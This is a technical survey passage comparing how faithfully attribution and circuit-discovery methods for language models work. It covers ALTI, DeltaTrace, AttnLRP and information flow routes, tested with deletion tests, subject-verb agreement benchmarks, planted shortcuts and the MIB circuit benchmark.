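Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the model's original prediction falls when the tokens a method ranks highest are deleted, averaged over a few chosen shares of the input. A higher score is better. If deleting the top 20% and 40% of tokens ranked by method A lowers the probability by 0.4 and 0.6, method A scores 0.5. Method B scores 0.2, so it does worse on this test.

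Sufficiency keeps only the highest-ranked words and averages the drop from the original probability across several cutoffs, so lower is better. If the original probability is 0.9, and method A's top 20% of words give 0.6 and its top 40% give 0.8, its sufficiency is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Sufficiency can disagree with comprehensiveness, which removes the highest-ranked words instead. If two sentences state the same fact and a method ranks one of them first, that sentence is enough to preserve the answer, so the method scores well on sufficiency, but it scores poorly on comprehensiveness because the model can still use the other sentence when the first is removed.

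The area under the deletion curve combines the results for every share of the text deleted. We first rescale the probabilities so that the full text scores 1 and the empty text scores 0. Method A's curve becomes 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0, 0, with an area of 0.275. Method B's area is 0.45, so Method A does better on this measure, where smaller is better.

Recent papers call the area under this curve the RISE score. Pan and colleagues compute it from the log-probability of the model's whole response, and they mask tokens in 20 steps by replacing them with the end-of-text token. They also keep the curve from rising again. If the rescaled score falls to 0.3 and then recovers to 0.6, they record 0.3 both times, so a brief drop caused by damaged text counts as if it had lasted.

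RISE uses only the order of the tokens. A related measure, MAS, also uses the sizes of their attribution scores. Suppose that masking the first 20% of tokens lowers the rescaled response score to 0.5. If those tokens held half of the total attribution, MAS adds no penalty. If they held 80%, only 20% of the total remains, and MAS adds a penalty of 0.3, the difference between 0.5 and 0.2.

### ALTI's results on text classifiers

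In 2022 Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on three BERT-type models, using three sets of reviews and a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. On average, ALTI was 58% better on comprehensiveness and 38% better on sufficiency than integrated gradients, the best of the gradient-based methods they tried.

ALTI's gain over integrated gradients varied a lot. On short film reviews with DistilBERT, comprehensiveness was 0.332 for ALTI and 0.295 for integrated gradients, a gain of 13%. On Yelp reviews with BERT, the scores were 0.255 and 0.111, a gain of 130%. Another table in the same paper lists ALTI's score on Yelp with BERT as 0.221, which would make the gain 99%.

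One experiment by Ferrando and colleagues is directly relevant to information flow routes because it isolates the proximity rule. They kept the multiplication across layers and scored each summand by either its Euclidean distance from the total or its Euclidean length. For BERT on short film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.134 with length, 0.300 with distance, and 0.317 when the L1 norm replaced Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance did better than length on both measures for all three models and all four datasets. Most of ALTI's advantage over the length-based method therefore seems to come from measuring closeness to the total.

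The comparison with integrated gradients is less reliable. Integrated gradients gives a signed score to each entry of a token's vector, and Ferrando and colleagues combined these scores by taking their Euclidean length, which discards the signs. A word that opposed the prediction could then rank near the top, and removing it would raise the prediction's probability instead of lowering it. ALTI's scores have no signs either, but integrated gradients might have done better if the study had kept its signs. The study also included no LRP or perturbation-based methods.

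Ferrando and colleagues also compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's top tokens were more similar across the models than those of the gradient-based methods. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always ranked the longest words first would give the same top tokens for all ten models.

### DeltaTrace: slopes between two runs

Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, but masking a word is a large change. Liang and colleagues designed DeltaTrace to deal with this. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a reference prompt, in which the end-of-text marker replaces all the tokens under study. The response stays the same in both runs. DeltaTrace then works backward through the model as a gradient calculation would, but replaces each derivative with the slope between the two runs:

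slope = (output in original run − output in reference run) / (input in original run − input in reference run).

For the earlier unit with a threshold of 10, gradient×input gives an input of 10.1 a score of 10.1. If the input is 0 in the reference run, the slope between the runs is 0.1/10.1, or about 0.0099. Multiplying this slope by the input's change of 10.1 gives 0.1, which is the actual change in the output.

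The same approach corrects the softmax step. If one of two inputs rises from 0 to 1.1 while the other stays at 0, the first input's attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Multiplying the derivative at the end point by 1.1 gives a rise of 0.21, while using the slope between the runs gives the actual rise of 0.25.

For a product, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the other factor's average over the two runs. In the earlier example, an attention weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the value it multiplies rises from 0 to 4. DeltaTrace assigns 0.375 × 4 = 1.5 to the value and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the weight, whereas AttnLRP assigns 1 to each.

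Together, these rules make DeltaTrace's token scores add up to the change in the response's log-probability.

### Seven methods on Qwen3-8B

In October 2026 Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on the model Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. The examples cover 13 tasks. In six, the model must find facts planted in a long text, and in four it must follow a chain of variable assignments. The other three are HotpotQA and MoreHopQA, which require combining facts, and MATH, which contains mathematics problems.

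The table gives RISE scores for five of the methods, averaged within each group of tasks. The other two methods also alter the input. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a second model, and context length probing measures how a prediction changes as the model receives more of the text.

| RISE score (lower is better) | Sentence erasure | AttnLRP | Information flow routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
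|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts (6 tasks) | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Variable chains (4 tasks) | 0.416 | 0.335 | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| HotpotQA | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

Information flow routes had better RISE and MAS scores than AttnLRP and sentence erasure on all 13 tasks. The margin was usually large, but it was small on the task with eight planted facts to look up, where information flow routes scored 0.371 and AttnLRP scored 0.377. DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on ten tasks, and FlashTrace, which also uses ALTI's proximity rule, had the best on the other three. Information flow routes beat DeltaTrace on two of those three.

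The scores for the six older methods match those Pan and colleagues published in February 2026, apart from rounding, so the two papers provide only one set of measurements for these methods.

Pan and colleagues' comparison also favoured DeltaTrace over the older methods. The test measures the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. DeltaTrace explained the whole response, but Pan and colleagues used information flow routes, AttnLRP and sentence erasure to explain only the final answer. Their results suggest that this affected the scores. When they continued information flow routes back through every reasoning token, the method's RISE score on MoreHopQA improved from 0.146 to 0.116, which was better than FlashTrace's. This longer version took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace.

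The mismatch applies equally to information flow routes and AttnLRP, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. The choice of model might, because LXT's developers warn that AttnLRP's scores on Qwen 3 are biased towards the first token. But a fault specific to Qwen 3 can't be the whole explanation, because Pan and colleagues found a similar gap on Llama-3.1-8B, where the average RISE score on the long-text tasks was 0.206 for information flow routes and 0.398 for AttnLRP.

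### How much of the known evidence the methods recovered

For 11 of the 13 tasks, Liang and colleagues also knew which sentences contained the evidence. They selected each method's highest-scored tokens and measured how much of the evidence those tokens included. The selection was up to 10% of the text for planted facts and 10 to 30% for variable chains. On HotpotQA, they counted the questions for which the top 30% included every supporting fact.

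| Evidence recovered (higher is better) | Sentence erasure | AttnLRP | Information flow routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | 16% | 19% | 34% | 36% | 48% |
| Variable chains | 30% | 79% | 79% | 77% | 88% |
| HotpotQA | 35% | 88% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

DeltaTrace recovered the most evidence on all ten tasks with planted facts or variable chains. AttnLRP did best on HotpotQA, but by only one question out of 48. On variable chains, AttnLRP and information flow routes recovered the same amount of evidence, although their RISE scores were 0.335 and 0.135. On the task with four planted facts to look up, DeltaTrace recovered 47% of the evidence and information flow routes 33%, but information flow routes had the better RISE score. A response can depend on words outside the planted sentences, so a method that finds more of the evidence won't always be better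 at predicting the effect of masking.

Recovery figures also depend heavily on the set-up. For the shortest variable chains, Pan and colleagues reported that the top 10% of tokens included 14% of the evidence with information flow routes and 70% with FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues used the same 10% limit but found information flow routes ahead, with 81% against 72% for FlashTrace. They ranked only the tokens in the passage, which may explain part of the difference.

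Liang and colleagues compared only DeltaTrace and FlashTrace on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. DeltaTrace had the better RISE score on nine of the 13 tasks and found every supporting fact for 96% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 58% for FlashTrace.

### Deleted text and what the model saw in training

Models that predict the next word are trained on few texts with half their words missing. If deleting words changes a model's output, the model may have depended on those words, or it may handle such unusual text badly. An attribution method could therefore score well by picking tokens whose removal produces text the model handles badly.

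Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested whether the altered texts were out of distribution for two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow general instructions. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-following version, replacing the important words with mask or unknown-word tokens put at least 93% of the film-review sentences out of distribution. Erasing the words put between 20% and 81% out of distribution, depending on the attribution method. For the fine-tuned version, the share never exceeded 2.3%.

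The objection is therefore weaker for ALTI's 2022 results than for the 2026 comparison. Ferrando and colleagues used fine-tuned classifiers built on models trained to fill in masked words. The 2026 test used Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and filled its prompts with end-of-text markers.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rewrite the important words instead of deleting them. They mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and a second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with words meant to change the classifier's answer. It might turn "a warm and funny film" into "a dull and tedious film". If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. An attribution method does well if few changes are enough to change the answer. With three different editors, only 1 to 11% of the rewritten sentences were out of distribution for the instruction-following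 model. The editors also produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, while erasing and masking produced inconsistent ones.

For the fine-tuned model on film-review sentences, one editor had to change an average of 33.5% of the tokens with gradient norm, 35.5% with erasure and 40.5% with gradient×input. It had to change 44.1% with KernelSHAP, 44.6% with random scores and 45.7% with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because only five points on the path were used and because of the rescaling described earlier. For the instruction-following model the differences were smaller, and on a set of news articles no method consistently beat random scores.

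With fluent rewriting, a changed answer doesn't prove that the original word mattered, because the editor is given the target answer and can write a strongly negative word into almost any gap. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts. They tested the approach only on classification.

Another solution is to train the model on masked text so that such text is no longer unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance, and validity means that training covered interventions of that kind. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, was trained to restore texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked, so a mask token is a familiar sign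 of missing information.

This makes the effect of masking a word easier to interpret, but only for models trained this way. It also doesn't solve erasure's problem with repeated evidence, because Madsen and colleagues score each token by how much the logit changes when only that token is masked.

### Methods that keep more of the input

Some deletion tests remove tokens at random instead of in order of rank. Each token stays in the text with a probability equal to its score, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. But a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. Suppose method A scores four words 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, and method B scores them 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Both methods rank the words the same way, but A keeps 0.88 words on average and B keeps 1.6. If the test measures how well the remaining words preserve the output, B has an unfair advantage.

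*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows how large this effect can be. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while integrated gradients kept 18. On the uncorrected sufficiency test, where higher is better, random scores reached 0.132 and integrated gradients reached 0.089.

The paper's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target. In the example, a power of ½ turns method A's scores into method B's, and the two methods then get the same result. The test repeats this for targets from 5% to 95% and takes the area under the curve. After the correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both models tested, as they should. However, most methods beat random scores only at targets above 50%, which suggests that the methods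 were poor at identifying a small set of decisive words.

The same paper introduces Grad-ELLM, which combines a gradient with the kind of split that contribution-based methods use. In each layer, it takes the vector that a token supplies to the attention block, multiplies each entry by the logit's gradient for that entry, and adds up the products. It then weights the total by how well the token's key matches the query and sets negative results to zero. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected comprehensiveness test for both models, with 0.919 on one (random scores got 0.779) and 0.520 on the other (random scores got 0.499). The larger lead depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, without which Grad-ELLM would average about 0.55 on that model, behind plain attention weights at 0.57.

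Ordinary deletion tests don't have this flaw because they remove the same share of tokens for every method, so the correction doesn't cast doubt on ALTI's 2022 results or the RISE scores for Qwen3-8B. The corrected test still replaces the vectors of removed tokens with zeros, so it doesn't solve the problem of strange text.

### Do deletion tests favour methods built on deletion?

Erasure scores each token by the effect of removing it alone. If a deletion test removes tokens in the same way and measures the same output, no other method can pick a better first token. Erasure can lose this advantage at later steps, because it doesn't measure the effect of removing several tokens together. It gives low scores to repeated evidence, so the test removes that evidence late and the deletion curve stays high.

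Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work that found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour perturbation-based methods. The proposed explanation is that altered inputs are unlike the training data. If a model reacts oddly when a word is missing, both the method and the test will measure that reaction.

The results in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) are consistent with this. Their test and the version of erasure they tested both replace whole sentences with end-of-text markers. Erasure had a better RISE score than integrated gradients in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset in their main results. For Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added, erasure scored 0.195 and integrated gradients 0.204, where lower is better. Walker and Ewetz also checked whether the methods spread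 their scores evenly over the sentences needed for the solution. On that measure, where higher is better, erasure scored 0.230 and integrated gradients 0.582. The measure penalises uneven scores as well as missed sentences, so it doesn't settle which method was more faithful, but it shows that erasure's small lead depended on the type of test.

Other results suggest that the bias is limited. Erasure was one of the better methods in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test, which rewrites words instead of deleting them. In the comparison on Qwen3-8B, sentence erasure did much worse than information flow routes, although it used the same kind of masking as that comparison's test. This may be partly because sentence erasure gave every token in a sentence the same score, while the test masked tokens individually.

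DeltaTrace is more closely connected to the test because its reference prompt, which has the end-of-text marker in place of every token under study, is also the end point of the deletion curve. DeltaTrace therefore divides up exactly the fall in log-probability that the test spreads over 20 steps. No other method does this, and a test that removed words differently might show a smaller lead for DeltaTrace. But DeltaTrace also recovered the most evidence on 10 of 11 tasks, a measure that doesn't involve masking, so the shared end point probably doesn't explain its whole advantage.

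Information flow routes computes its scores without masking any of the text, so its lead over AttnLRP can't come from any resemblance to the test. The 2026 comparison is therefore better evidence for ALTI's proximity rule than the 2022 tests on classifiers, at least for ranking input tokens. The comparison doesn't test the connections between components that Ferrando and Voita wanted to find, and interventions inside the model give less favourable results for those.

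## Tests where the right answer is known

Deletion tests require altering the text, but researchers can avoid this if they already know which words should get high scores. They can work this out from grammar, which determines the form of a verb, or they can plant a shortcut in the training data and check that the model learned it.

### Finding the subject of a verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. Arras and colleagues built a benchmark from about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences of this kind. Each has one to four distractors between the subject and the verb. Distractors are nouns like "cabinet" that are singular when the subject is plural, or the reverse, so making the verb agree with the nearest noun gives the wrong form. A grammar parser marked the subjects. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb hidden, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 received only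 the words before the verb, typically eight or nine tokens.

The six models chose the right verb form in 92 to 97% of sentences. For those sentences, Arras and colleagues used each attribution method to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, then checked whether the method gave the subject a high score.

One of their four metrics, mean reciprocal rank, divides 1 by the subject's place in the ranking and averages the results across sentences. A method that ranks the subject first in one sentence, second in another and fourth in a third scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.58. When the subject has several tokens, the highest-ranked token counts.

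| Mean reciprocal rank | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
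| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit did best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models. Gradient×input did no better than random scores on GPT-2 small. Gradient norm came first on BERT-base but was close to random on Llama.

Results on two other metrics were broadly similar. On GPT-2 small, the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens in 87% of sentences for ALTI-Logit and 71% for AttnLRP. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 69% and 88%. On the other metric, the subject's share of all positive scores, LRP narrowly beat ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, by 0.37 to 0.34, and no method exceeded 0.41 on any model. Most of the positive score therefore went to grammatically irrelevant words.

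The fourth metric requires a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other token. Random scores get 0.5 on this metric. Only gradient×input matched or beat that, though it was one of the least accurate methods on the other metrics. Gradient norm got 0.04 on BERT because its scores are never negative, so nearly every token outside the subject counted as an error. Arras and colleagues concluded that the metric's assumption about signs was wrong.

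The researchers could not explain why the order reversed between GPT-2 and Llama. In the five Llama examples they showed, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the marker that opens the text. A subject that ranks second behind this marker gets only 1/2, which may account for part of the drop. Two of the researchers had also helped develop AttnLRP, but the GPT-2 results give little sign that the benchmark was designed to favour it.

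The benchmark includes neither information flow routes nor plain ALTI, but an earlier experiment gives some evidence about ALTI's shares. Ferrando and colleagues (2023) compared ALTI-Logit with a simpler version that leaves out the shares and assumes each position still represents its original word. The two did about equally well overall, but ALTI-Logit did better when the relevant word was far from the prediction, especially in subject-verb agreement. ALTI's shares therefore seem to capture something useful about how words mix across layers.

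### An error in the earlier labels

That 2023 study also used sentences with distractors, but it marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer. In "The guide says that the keys to the cabinet are", the first subject is "guide", although "are" agrees with "keys". A method that correctly picked "keys" would therefore get a lower score.

The study reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, whereas Arras and colleagues found 0.81 and attributed the difference to errors in the labels. Such errors lower the scores of accurate methods most, since random scores are equally likely to pick the wrong subject or the right one. A good method can therefore look much closer to chance than it is.

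### Does the model use the subject?

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels applies even when the labels are correct, because a model could choose the right verb for a reason other than the one labelled.

The distractors rule out one such reason, which is that the model matches the verb to the most recent noun. Transformers can learn to do this. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) trained small transformers on sentences in which the verb agreed with both the subject and the most recent noun. In new sentences where the two nouns differed in number, such as "My newt near the elephants runs", the models tended to follow the most recent noun. A model that always did this would choose the wrong verb in every sentence of Arras and colleagues' benchmark, and they scored only the sentences that a model got right.

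Sentences can contain other cues to whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "Many people have", the word "many" already shows that the verb should be plural, and Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of test sentences for this reason. BERT can also use words after the verb, such as "their" in "The dogs are wagging their tails". A method that gives "their" a high score may be describing BERT correctly and still do worse on the test.

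Experiments inside BERT partly support the benchmark's premise. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) reports that changing how BERT represented the subject's number had predictable effects on its choice of verb form. Information about number starts at the subject's position. But if the sentence has another cue, such as a second verb that agrees with the subject, the information also spreads to other positions in the middle layers. So the verb form depends on the subject's number, but the subject may not be the only word that supplies it.

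Changing only the subject is a more direct check. If replacing "keys" with "key" reverses the model's choice of verb, the choice depended on that word. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses such pairs of sentences to study which attention heads affect the verb. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also includes prompts with broken word order, such as "There key near the boxes", so that the model has to rely on the noun itself instead of its usual position.

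A benchmark could keep only the sentences that pass such a check, but an unfaithful method might still do well on them. The distractors always come after the subject, so a rule that highlighted the first noun would often be right without using the model.

### Planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut gives researchers much better evidence of what the model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented tokens to film reviews and online comments and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In the second, these tokens counted only if a third token was also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger.

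They then confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts where only the invented tokens indicated the label, every model trained with a shortcut was right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing.

The table shows the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. For a two-token shortcut, only the top two places counted. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. LIME is a perturbation-based method that masks random words and fits a linear formula to the results, much as ContextCite does with sentences.

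| Average precision | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gradient×input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Results also depended on a method's settings. For the shortcut based on word order in short film reviews, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.71 with the mask token as its baseline and 0.14 with the padding token. Easy shortcuts could also make a method look better than it was. Gradient×input on the LSTM found all the single-token shortcuts, but its precision fell to 0.35 on one of the two-token versions.

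Planting a shortcut makes the right answer certain but the test less realistic, since few real words determine a label perfectly. Transformers with a planted circuit have the same limitation. *Tracr* (2023), which turns a readable program into a transformer's weights, calls tests on such models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method that misses an obvious planted shortcut is unlikely to be reliable on subtler ones, but finding the obvious one doesn't guarantee that it will find the others.

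### Planted evidence in generative models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews and gave it a less extreme shortcut. They put actors' names into 0.3% of the training reviews, pairing one name with positive reviews and another with negative ones. When they later put the "negative" name into positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%, so the model relied heavily on the name but still used the rest of the review.

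Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish this name from random names. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, selects the attention heads with the largest direct effects on the label and splits those effects by source position. The method resembles ALTI-Logit without ALTI's shares. Head-based Token Attribution separated the names about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another, and both methods beat integrated gradients. It needed one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

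However, Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after finding that a few late heads handled this shortcut, so the test suited it unusually well. They also warn that the method scores positions rather than the original words. When a model processes a whole sentence instead of relying on a shortcut, the sentence's meaning may accumulate at the full stop, which then gets a high score in place of the words that supplied the meaning.

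Researchers can also plant text in the prompt instead of the training data. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traced manipulated answers back to malicious passages hidden in long prompts. The method averages the largest attention weights in each passage and repeats this for random subsets of the passages. On HotpotQA, its precision and recall were both 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, a perturbation-based method. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per example, and TracLLM took more than 100. Simple attention scores can therefore work well for this purpose, although finding a passage written to control the answer is much easier than ranking ordinary words.

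Labels are harder to define when a model writes a longer answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". "Black" explains the meaning of "noir", but "Le chien est" also helps the model predict it. On 120 questions, integrated gradients gave 29% of the credit to words the model had already written and 25% to the question. Counting the 29% as an error would be wrong if the aim was to explain the next word, but reasonable if the aim was to find which part of the prompt mattered.

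*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 2,000 paragraphs, each joining part of a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. Two language models labelled the relevant words. The metric subtracts the story's share of the total score from the relevant words' share, so a method without negative scores can't exceed 1. HETA has no negative scores, yet its reported result on Llama-3.1-70B is 5.10. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the results are poor evidence for ranking methods.

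A method that finds planted words may still miss the effect of an omission, because a missing word isn't there to receive a score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested scores for a language model's internal features, using pairs of texts that differed by a known insertion or deletion. Attribution achieved 0.792 at locating inserted sentiment but only 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance.

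### From one model family to another

The agreement and shortcut tests both show that the best method for one model family can do badly on another. A reversal between BERT and an LSTM is not very surprising, because the networks are very different. But GPT-2 and Llama are both transformers that predict the next word, and Arras and colleagues point out that most of their components are similar. Nobody could have safely predicted the reversal between these two from their architectures.

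Rankings were more stable within a model family, but they still changed somewhat with model size. The leading method was the same for both sizes of GPT-2 and both sizes of Llama. On BERT, gradient norm had the best mean reciprocal rank on the base model, and AttnLRP had the best on the large one. On Llama, ALTI-Logit beat LRP on the smaller model but lost to it on the larger one.

Researchers still apply existing rankings of attribution methods to new models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to study language models' mistakes because of its "superior attribution faithfulness". The agreement results support that choice for Llama 3 but not for GPT-2.

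The same caution applies to ALTI. Ferrando and Voita used information flow routes on GPT-2 small and Llama 2-7B. ALTI-Logit, a related method, has encouraging results on GPT-2. On Llama 3 it scored well above chance but clearly behind AttnLRP. In the deletion tests on Llama-3.1-8B, however, information flow routes did better than AttnLRP. The two results don't contradict each other, because the deletion tests used a different ALTI-based method and much longer texts, but neither is enough to rank the methods on Llama in general.

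A researcher working with a new model family would learn more from a small subject-verb agreement test on that model than from a ranking of methods on another family. The test could include only sentences where changing the subject changes the verb. Comparing ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on a few hundred sentences would take little compute once both methods ran on the model.

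## Tests that intervene inside the model

Researchers can't tell from tests on input tokens whether ALTI was a good choice for scoring the connections between a model's components. They have to compare the selected connections with circuits found by other methods, or remove the rest of the model and check whether its behaviour stays the same.

### Comparing information flow routes with known circuits

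Ferrando and Voita checked their method on GPT-2 Small with two tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by activation patching. One is the "Mary and John" task, known as indirect object identification. In the other, called greater-than, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Ferrando and Voita counted an attention head as active on a prompt if at least one of its connections had a share above 0.03, and recorded how often each head was active.

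On both tasks, the heads in the known circuits were among the most active, but so were many others. In the "Mary and John" task, several heads outside the circuit were active on almost every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then ran the method on prompts with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", and compared how often each head was active on the two kinds of prompt. The extra heads were equally active on both, so the comparison removed them. It also removed heads that attend to the previous token, although they belong to the known circuit.

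This is encouraging but weak evidence of faithfulness. Ferrando and Voita give no overall figure for the overlap, and they don't test whether the model could still answer using only the routes. Their reference circuits also come from patching, which they consider unreliable.

Ferrando and Voita's main evidence against patching comes from the greater-than task. The researchers who found the circuit for this task used contrasting prompts in which the first year ended in 01. When Ferrando and Voita ran information flow routes on such prompts, the same heads were active as on the original prompts. When the year ended in 00 instead, the "greater-than" heads became less important. They conclude that 01 was a poor contrast because the model still has to rule out 00 as an ending. They also conclude that patching results depend on a person's choice of template.

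Patching results depend on the template, but the comparison between 01 and 00 doesn't show that patching gave a wrong answer. If the second year must be higher, a first year ending in 01 rules out two endings and one ending in 00 rules out one, so the two contrasts require almost the same amount of reasoning. Information flow routes also can't detect a change in what a head writes if the size of its contribution stays similar. A head might write "above 32" on one prompt and "above 01" on the other and be equally active on both. Patching would detect the difference, because swapping one output for the other changes which numbers the model predicts.

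### How MIB scores a circuit

*MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests circuits by intervention. It covers four tasks: the "Mary and John" task, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenging part. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. *MIB* leaves out pairs of model and task where the model can't do the task or splits numbers into separate digits.

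Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual. For "Mary and John" it is the version with a third name, and for arithmetic it is the same question with different numbers. After patching every connection outside the circuit, the benchmark measures *m*, the difference between the logits of the right answer and an alternative. The circuit's faithfulness is

*f* = (*m* with the circuit − *m* with nothing kept) / (*m* with the full model − *m* with nothing kept).

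Suppose the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3 in the full model, by 0.5 in a model with every connection replaced, and by 2.5 in the circuit. Then *f* = (2.5 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out the heads that lower the logit of "Mary", the difference might be 4.25, which gives *f* = 1.5.

Whether an *f* of 1.5 is better than 1 depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two metrics. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot *f* against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. A higher CPR is better, which favors finding components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, and it is lowest for circuits that behave like the full model,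 including its mistakes, so lower is better. The benchmark adds the connections with the highest scores first for CPR, and those with the largest absolute scores first for CMD.

As a rough guide, CMDs of 0.03 and 0.42 mean that about 3% and 42% of the connections were enough to reproduce the behaviour. Random circuits, by comparison, usually recover almost nothing until they contain half the connections, and *f* then rises to 1 when they contain all of them. The area under that curve is 0.25 and the area above it is 0.75, close to what Mueller and colleagues measured.

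### Information flow routes on MIB

The table shows CMD for information flow routes, random circuits and three versions of edge attribution patching. The version labelled "mean" replaces activations with their average over the task's prompts, so it needs no counterfactual text. The last column shows results for the version with integrated gradients.

| CMD (lower is better) | Random | Information flow routes | Attribution patching, mean | Attribution patching, counterfactual | With integrated gradients |
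|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
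| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

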